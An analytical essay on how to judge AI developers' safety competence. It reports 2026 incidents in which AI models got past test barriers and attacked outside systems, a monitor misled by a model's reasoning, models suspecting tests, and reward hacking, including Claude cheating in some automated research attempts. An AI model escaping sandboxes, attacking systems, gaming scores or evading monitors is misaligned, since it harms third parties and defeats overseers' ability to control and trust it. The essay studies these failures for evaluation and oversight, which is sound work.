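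Other differences could explain Google's silence equally well. Hugging Face had already announced OpenAI's break-in, and Mythos 5's software had run on other people's computers. Google could more plausibly regard its own incidents as minor. Anthropic was a few months away from selling shares to the public and had a reputation for caution to protect. With so few cases, one executive's judgement about whether to publish might account for the whole difference between Google and the others.

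Differences in how developers detected the incidents do not closely match differences in ownership. OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on models in use inside the company and on its largest training runs. Anthropic said its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". So two developers with different structures had both paid too little attention to tests, probably because they saw a test as a safe place for a model to misbehave. Google did not find its incidents itself either.

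AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing unusual activity. It had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so it had more reason to watch the connection than a developer that believed its models were offline. This probably explains its speed better than its status as a government body does.

### Why looking harder can produce more incidents

Suppose one developer's models commit ten break-ins, of which the developer finds two and publishes one. Another developer's models commit five, of which it finds four and publishes all four. The second developer appears to have had four times as many break-ins as the first, although it had half as many.

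Anthropic's incident total rose because the company searched more thoroughly. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff realised that their first search had missed a set of tests with internet access, and found the January incident among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

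A clean result after such a search is much stronger evidence than a clean record at a developer that has not looked. It still does not prove that nothing was missed, partly because Claude did much of the reviewing. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

xAI was not on Hindustan Times' September list of developers with recent breaches. Its models may have behaved better in tests, but xAI may also have run fewer tests or not searched the results. Its handling of Grok's earlier failures gives little reason to assume that its models behaved better.

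The same problem affects anyone who ranks developers. If the AI Safety Index's graders simply counted incidents, a company could improve its grade by not checking its transcripts.

### The pauses that followed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it noticed that Claude might have reached the internet and a day before it identified the three incidents. It later paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, though some high-risk tasks remained on hold. In February Anthropic had dropped its best-known pledge to pause, but it still paused part of its work.

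OpenAI stopped the test involved in the attack on 20 July. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of the internal research model that was mainly responsible. On 18 August, according to Fortune (2026), it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little compared with OpenAI's annual losses, but the delayed training may have cost far more.

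Neither Gulf News nor Hindustan Times mentions a pause at Google. Google had less to investigate, because its agents had not coordinated an attack or escaped from the company's own systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI both added monitoring that can interrupt a model. OpenAI's tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action is safer, since an agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour.

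Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move was part of an effort that began in April, before Anthropic knew about any of the break-ins, so it was not a response to them. It is better evidence of foresight than of corrective action, although the effort did not cover the tests where the incidents occurred.

Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Their departures may have been unrelated to the attack, but the company lost experienced people when it needed them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, nevertheless called OpenAI's pause a positive sign.

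### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI first invited METR and Redwood to work at its offices for two days. It then invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. The agents' records were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI systems to analyse them.

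OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope. METR could therefore describe in detail how the agents behaved but could not judge whether managers should have stopped them earlier.

The investigators took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the investigation. METR acknowledged that it had considered whether its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. METR's openness about this is admirable, but investigators who depend on developers to invite them will always have some reason to be tactful.

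Anthropic agreed to broader terms in September. METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could also share confidential information with METR. These terms come closer to what METR thinks an investigator needs. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models and search the training data for similar behaviour.

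METR's other work at Anthropic suggests that broad access does not always lead to a full public account. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) noted that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but had removed nothing. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

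Independent directors, such as those on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or those elected by Anthropic's trust, could press for an investigation on terms management had not chosen. This would be harder for directors at Meta, since Zuckerberg can replace them.

### Repairs by December 2026

Closer study contradicted Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents. In July the company had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that its models had ignored or misread strong evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In July it had also been encouraged that an internal research model stopped after recognising a real target, but when researchers reran that test from different points, the model usually kept attacking. Anthropic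 deserves credit for publishing the correction, but its safety tests had not revealed that Mythos 5 could behave so badly.

Later models got past barriers much less often in Anthropic's tests. The company gave the models more than 1,800 tasks behind a deliberately weakened barrier, and most of the tasks could be solved only by getting past it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the barrier in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some of this improvement may be misleading, because Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

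OpenAI had another incident in September despite its first round of repairs, so it paused training again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It resumed training with its most capable models cut off from the internet, and AISI also decided to run its future tests offline. Offline tests protect outsiders only if models cannot get past the barrier, and OpenAI's agents had broken through one in July.

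## Which evidence shows that a developer is competent at safety

Much of what the public knows about any developer's safety work comes from the developer's own tests, including Anthropic's figures on how rarely Mythos 5.2 got past a barrier. Outsiders who want to judge whether a company can find and fix dangerous behaviour must decide how much to trust each kind of evidence. The table lists six kinds, starting with the easiest to fake.

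| Evidence | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated commitments | What the developer wants people to expect of it | Breaking a promise may cost nothing |
| Published safety frameworks | How carefully the developer has planned for dangers | The developer can rewrite its rules and usually decides whether it has followed them |
| System cards | What the developer tested and found | The developer chooses the tests and what to leave out |
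| Tests run by outsiders | How a model behaves when somebody else sets the task | The result may depend on the task, or the model may recognise the test |
| Decisions that cost money | What the developer does when caution is expensive | The cost may be small, or the motive commercial |
| Incident records | How models behaved and how quickly staff noticed | A developer that searches less finds less |

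The order is rough, since a frank system card is better evidence than a careless outside test. Incident records come last because victims can contradict a false account, though a developer can still hide an incident that nobody else noticed.

### Promises and frameworks

Sixteen companies have made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, starting with seven in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, uses a detailed rubric to score the companies' public disclosures on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

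The study measures whether outsiders can confirm that a company kept its promises, which is useful but weaker evidence of how good its security is. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because describing defences in detail can help thieves and a careful company might say little.

Some newer promises have not yet required any sacrifice. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Hassabis said he would support a pause, but none of them offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that they all wanted other well-resourced developers, including those in China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

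A safety framework is harder to fake than a promise because critics can look for gaps in it. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research nonprofit, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached 52%, so almost half the marks were for things no developer was doing properly. Most companies had not put a number on how much risk they would accept.

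SaferAI may be asking too much of a young industry. Aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from decades of flights, but nobody has comparable data on losing control of an AI system. The missing data could explain why all the scores were low, but not why some companies scored four times as high as others, since no company had it.

A good framework also achieves little if staff do not follow it. Google told the Institute that it had fully implemented its framework. Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. Nobody outside the companies has checked these answers, so OpenAI may have made less progress than the others or may just have been more candid.

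### System cards

System cards are more informative than frameworks because they give results for a particular model. But the developer usually designs the tests, runs most of them and writes the report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models rarely reported results on benchmarks of responsible behaviour, and that developers had become less transparent in 2025 after improving the year before.

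A developer can easily leave out an expensive test, such as an uplift trial. These trials compare how well people do on a task related to a dangerous activity when some have an AI model's help and others have only ordinary tools. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. The Institute found none for any of the flagship models it examined. Anthropic may have thought the two Opus models were similar enough for the earlier results to apply, but a reader of the Opus 4.7 system card would have to trust that they were.

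A developer may also release a different version of a model from the one it tested. Google told the Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card did not mention them. Anthropic and Meta said they had released the same versions they tested. Google's changes were probably harmless, but late changes can affect safety, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models became easier to jailbreak during development.

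Bad results in a system card are more believable than good ones, because a developer has little reason to invent them. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 reported increases in both deception and manipulation. This is evidence of xAI's honesty on this point, but the company released the model anyway, which is evidence against its ability or willingness to fix a fault.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The AI Safety Index combines several of these kinds of evidence. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire.

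Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each reviewer graded the companies only in domains that matched their expertise. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score. On the scale it used, an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

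| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

One passage in the Institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables give it a C. The tables are probably right, because a C+ is worth 2.3 and OpenAI scored slightly less.

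The governance grade is narrower than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: how openly a company describes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated staff who raised concerns. The fourth covers the company's structure and mandate, including whether it has enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. Whistleblowing matters because staff often know about a danger before anyone else does. But a company could do well on all three whistleblowing indicators without giving anyone the power to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes.

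One objection to the Index is that it rewards disclosure. The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the first five places, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered it. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but a company with good safety practices would score badly if its legal department kept them secret. The Future of Life Institute says the Index aims to pressure companies to meet higher standards by making their safety practices visible and comparable. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions.

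The Institute also accepts that it cannot verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It appears to have made at least one mistake itself, printing a reply about Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenAI's column of the published survey as well as in Google's. The mistake is minor, but the reviewers relied on the same collection of evidence.

Each reviewer also decides how much weight to give each indicator. One might care mostly about a company's tests for biological weapons, and another about its record on user privacy. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F. Small differences, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, therefore mean very little.

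The large differences are harder to dismiss. xAI received a lower grade than Anthropic in all six domains, so reweighting the domains could not reverse their order. Reviewers would have to judge the evidence differently in several domains, which is unlikely given xAI's failures with Grok.

The third objection is that the publisher campaigns on the subject it grades. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), the Institute's announcement of the previous edition, is on a page that links to the Institute's multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation and to a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. One indicator in the Index is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so a company can lose credit for rejecting a policy the publisher supports.

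A panel that favours companies that share its worries is a more serious problem than a harsh panel, because the bias would change the companies' ranking. Reviewers lowered Mistral's grade for playing down the risks of advanced AI. If Mistral is right about those risks, part of its low grade reflects disagreement rather than a lack of skill. Mistral also complained to Axios that the Index penalised open models, which customers can adapt with their own safeguards and outsiders can examine. But Mistral also had weak results on safety benchmarks, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of superintelligence.

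The Index is therefore most useful for finding companies that do very little. It is much less useful for deciding which of the top three is best at fixing a dangerous model, because most of its indicators cover what companies write and disclose. Its evidence also dates from before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public.

### Tests run by outsiders

UK AISI argues for independent evaluations because outside testers can check a developer's claims without having a product to sell. It accepts that these evaluations cannot provide confident assurance that a system is safe. A test can find a fault, but passing it shows only that the model behaved well in the situations the testers tried.

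Outsiders also have limited access to information. AISI has no regulatory power and receives no information about how developers train their models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. The public may therefore learn that AISI tested a model but not what it found.

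The Future of Life Institute collected details of the access given to outside testers. OpenAI and Google each gave their testers at most three weeks of continuous access before a release. OpenAI also provided versions of its model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and let some testers read the model's written reasoning. This access is much better than an ordinary customer's because it lets testers find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. But OpenAI said the outside tests finished only after many of its own staff had started using the model, so they came too late to prevent harm during that early internal use.

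The same few organisations also test several developers' models. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, has tested models for OpenAI, Google and Meta. Irregular, the contractor involved in several of the 2026 break-ins, appears on the Institute's lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. A weakness in one firm's methods could therefore make several developers look safe.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

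In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from different developers on the same 17 benchmarks. These cover reward hacking, prompt injection, manipulative design, ideological bias and other hazards. Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia.

A reward-hacking test gives a model a task it can do properly or cheat on. The tracker's version has 25 scenarios. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a similar test whose shortcuts include skipping a required check, guessing the answer from nearby information, and tampering with the code that grades the work.

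Gray Swan reports how often a prompt injection attack succeeds within 15 attempts. According to iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch's coverage, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter warned that attackers now use long passages resembling computer code, which models treat as genuine instructions.

The table combines figures from iAfrica and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Lower numbers are better, and a dash means neither outlet gives a figure.

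| Model | Developer | Reward hacking | Successful prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | – | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | – | 64.7% |
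| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | – | 94.3% |

Different Google models are at the bottom of one list and the top of the other. Flash is Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, while Argon is its flagship. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's flagship, so comparing it with Gemini 3.8 Flash is weak evidence of which company is better at preventing reward hacking. A fair comparison would be between Argon and Astra, or between Flash and a small OpenAI model.

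With only 25 scenarios, small differences are also unreliable. If all the scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario. Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios to reach 50.9%, so its result is harder to attribute to chance.

Rates of reward hacking also depend heavily on the tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found the behavior more than 43 times as common in one set of tasks as in another. METR suggested this was because models could see the full scoring code in the first set, which made cheating easier. A developer could therefore seem to have solved the problem just by switching to tasks that hide the scoring code.

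Even a flagship model that does very well on one safety test can do badly on a related one. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But UK AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, may behave better, but its 0.8% result for reward hacking is not evidence that it would pass AISI's test.

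Gray Swan also found that models with downloadable weights were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. This weakens Mistral's argument that customers can add the safeguards they need. Some customers have the skill to do so, but many will run the model as it comes. Kolter argued that such a model should have reasonable alignment built in.

### Gray Swan's ties to the companies it tests

Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, also chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt releases. iAfrica calls him Gray Swan's chief scientist, while he describes himself on his website as its chief technical adviser. Gray Swan gave an OpenAI model its best reward-hacking score, and a good result for OpenAI also reflects well on his committee.

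Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises tests that leading labs use before releasing a model. According to *Gray Swan*, a web page summarising Anthropic's system card, the company tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, and the two companies jointly corrected grading errors in one of the benchmarks.

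Correcting a faulty benchmark is right, and the developer being tested may be the first to notice the fault. But the developer is more likely to notice errors that hurt its score than errors that help it. Gray Swan's customers may have another advantage, because they can train their models to resist its methods. Those models could then do better on the tracker than against an attacker who uses different methods.

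Gray Swan does not appear to have adjusted the published scores to please its partners. Google beat OpenAI and Anthropic on prompt injection. Nvidia helped to develop most of the benchmarks, yet its own model had the worst prompt-injection result that either outlet reported.

Clearer rules on conflicts of interest would still help. Apollo Research says it refuses any payment that depends on the outcome of its work, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of evaluations of that developer. Paul Christiano advises a US government centre that tests AI models. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and safety committee, it announced that he would stay out of all model evaluations at the centre and anything else there concerning OpenAI. It is unclear whether Kolter stays out of Gray Swan's work on OpenAI's models. He could do so, and could easily confirm it publicly.

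### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models using tests that each had developed for its own. Competitors are well suited to this because they understand how such models fail, have strong tests, and have no commercial reason to hide a rival's faults.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in high-stakes simulations, often over long conversations. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer the opposite result, so this is unusually good evidence for o3. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than the Claude models, particularly when testers asked for help with something harmful.

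In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but got more wrong, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba thought the right balance was probably somewhere in between. Which company's models scored better would have depended on whether a test counted only false answers or only unanswered questions.

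The exercise covered models that are now well out of date, and it required each company's permission. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude, but either company could end the arrangement at any time. A regular exchange with published results would be among the best evidence available, especially if it included Google and xAI.

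### Embedded evaluators and auditors

An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside a developer and can examine systems that customers never see. According to METR, a member of its staff spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Someone using Claude through its public interface could not have found these weaknesses, because the systems monitor Anthropic's own agents.

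In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators' access will depend on the terms they negotiate. If they can read training records and question staff, they could find out whether anyone ignored a warning. With access only to a finished model, they would learn little more than Gray Swan can from outside. They also need to be able to publish unwelcome findings, since METR's experience shows that a company can let an evaluator see a great deal and then remove much of it from the public report.

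Auditors check whether a company did what it said it would do. The companies that signed the White House accord in September are due to have outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord is voluntary, so those auditors can see only what the companies agree to show them. If a company limits an audit to written policies, the auditor could approve its procedures without learning that the company's models had attacked someone.

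Illinois law sets stronger terms, summarised by the Future of Life Institute. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an auditor every year and give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish under the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

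The Illinois auditor will decide whether a developer has met its obligations under the law, mainly those concerning its own safety framework. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a strict framework. Audits will be most useful if critics such as SaferAI keep examining the frameworks themselves.

### Costly decisions and incidents

Caution is more convincing when it costs money, but not every costly decision is evidence of competence. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not drop its restrictions on military use. That is strong evidence that it is willing to give up money, but almost no evidence that it can detect a deceptive model. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of competence, because its staff found specific faults before the public could use the model.

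The developer must also have made the decision itself. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, so the suspension doesn't show that Anthropic is competent at safety, even though it was expensive.

Who found an incident and what the developer did next are better evidence of competence than the number of incidents. The Institute grades companies partly on how they respond to major incidents, which is fairer than counting them. But its evidence comes largely from news reports and lawsuits, so companies with more users and more press attention will tend to have longer records. Many of the lawsuits are unresolved.

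### How to judge a developer

Somebody with an afternoon to assess a developer could work through these steps:

1. Find out which outsiders have tested its current models, what access they had and who paid them.
2. Compare models of the same size and tier, on at least two different kinds of test.
3. Look for a case where the developer's own staff found a serious fault, and check whether they delayed the release.
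4. For each known incident, find out who noticed it, how long that took and whether the same fault came back.
5. Use the developer's promises mainly to check whether it kept the earlier ones.

Google DeepMind is a useful example because the evidence on its safety competence is mixed. Outsiders have tested its models, and Gray Swan's results suggest that it is very good at protecting a flagship model from prompt injection. Mowshowitz reached a similar view of Argon from Google's own safety report.

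The evidence from reward hacking is less clear. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs, although Google's researchers had published a method in 2025 for preventing one kind of reward hacking. If Argon also cheats often, Google has probably not learned how to fix the problem in its products. If Argon rarely cheats, Google may know how to fix it but have put less effort into doing so in Flash, a cheaper model, and Flash's users would still be affected.

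Google has not publicly described cancelling a launch because of its own tests, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. The phased release of Argon comes closest. Google's record on incidents is weaker, because it learned of Gemini's three break-ins from a contractor. It has become better at keeping its promise to publish test results, which it did late for Gemini 2.5 Pro but on time for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon.

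On this evidence, Google is good at defending its best models against attackers, but it has not yet shown that it can reliably notice when its own models misbehave. The most useful additional evidence would be Argon's reward-hacking rate, followed by an example of Google's staff catching a serious incident before an outsider did.

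## Whether technically stronger labs do better alignment work

Google DeepMind employs some of the strongest AI researchers in the world, but one of its recent models cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. This fits poorly with a popular argument in AI safety, that labs with the most capable models, plenty of computing power and skilled staff do the best alignment research. There is fairly good evidence that capability helps alignment research, but less for two claims that people can easily infer from it. The evidence that more capable models behave better is mixed, and there is little reason to think that better technology by itself makes a developer safer overall.

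### The argument for working at the frontier

The best-known version of the argument comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic wrote that it existed largely because researchers needed to do safety work on "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. It gave four reasons why smaller models were not enough:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in models close to human ability.
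- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to know how a method's effects change as models grow, because they are most worried about models that do not exist yet.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

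The break-ins of 2026 support the idea that some dangers appear only in capable models. A 2023 model could hardly have attacked Hugging Face, so nobody could have studied that failure in one.

However, these are arguments for access to frontier models, which researchers can have without working for the company that builds them. METR and UK AISI have found serious faults in models they did not train. Lab staff still have a large advantage, because outsiders' access is usually brief and depends on the developer's permission.

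*The Checklist*, a later plan written from inside Anthropic, goes further by treating a shortage of chips, a botched training run or a missed technical breakthrough as a threat to the company's safety work, since that work depends on frontier technology. This may be true, but a company that reasons this way can justify almost any spending on capability as spending on safety.

### The objection that safety-minded labs speed up the danger

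In 2023, Anthropic itself raised the main objection, that research meant to make AI safer could lead companies to release dangerous technology sooner. It said it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once other companies' public models had nearly caught up.

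That precaution works only for a company willing to let others release the best models first. By 2026 Anthropic was competing for the lead and had told investors that its business depended on using AI to build better AI. It could still argue, as Kaplan did when the company dropped its pledge to pause, that competitors would build such models anyway. But that argument is weaker coming from a company that helps set the pace of development.

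The objection matters more if alignment is hard. If existing methods are nearly good enough, faster progress does little harm. If nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, every improvement brings a disaster closer, and frontier research is useful mainly for persuading people to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that the second situation might look like the first until very powerful systems existed, so good results on today's models cannot show whether the extra speed was worth it.

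It can also be hard to tell alignment work from capability work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. RLHF made models better at following instructions, which made them much easier to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research because later methods built on it, but a company with no interest in safety would also have had good reason to develop it.

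### What companies and universities publish

If strong labs do better alignment research, it should show in their papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. It divides credit for papers with authors from several institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half the paper and half its citations.

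| Institution | Generative AI papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The collection included 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities, but only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than the individual universities did.

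The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These terms appeared in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The companies had nine papers on medical uses and eight on misinformation, while the universities had 53 on each. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, the area in which Meta's rules for children failed badly.

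A keyword search misses papers that use other words, so these percentages are rough. But the gap is worrying because the companies have the best records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern for extreme future risks that draws attention away from present harms. They want developers to let outside researchers see records of how deployed systems behave.

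### Why citations do not measure safety

A citation shows that another researcher thought a paper was worth mentioning, but not that anyone used its method or that a model became safer as a result.

Papers can also attract citations because they help companies make better products. An OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback has about 13,000 citations, and Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit it. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total by almost three quarters. Many who cited it presumably wanted a more useful chatbot. Strauss and colleagues also warned that citation counts ignore originality, since universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later refine.

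The companies' success could reflect fame as much as better equipment. Computing power is not enough by itself. xAI and Meta have plenty of it but have published few safety papers or none. A lab's resources also help alignment research only if managers let the researchers use them, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received far less computing power than the company had promised.

### Automated alignment researchers

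A more direct way to test whether capability helps is to let a capable model do the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude looked for ways a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical on problems where an idea's success could be scored, and that the hard part was now designing good scores.

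In August 2026 a larger experiment produced the best evidence so far that capable models can help with alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten common faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. These models were small, with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, and anybody can download them.

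Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each fault. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked its code before the copy trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five copies could see the scores and build on one another's ideas. They continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. They could not train the small model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, or use material from the tests.

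The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method had closed. On each test, where a perfect result is 1, the calculation was:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. A method that did not improve the result on every test scored zero overall, so Claude could not succeed by fixing only the easiest.

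Claude reduced all ten faults. The share of the gap it closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, without a significant loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. For every fault, the best method also improved results on a test Claude had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

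The comparison was unfair because the human researchers could not test an idea and improve it, whereas Claude made roughly 150 attempts at each fault. Taking the best of 150 scores also favours lucky results. Anthropic reported that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception while humans closed 20%, but this compares the average of Claude's best methods with the average of all the human ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledged these problems and thought Claude would be most useful for finding promising methods that people could refine.

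Claude also cheated in 39 of its 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts. They did not test whether the repairs would last through further training on other tasks, which matters because developers train their products far more than the researchers trained these models.

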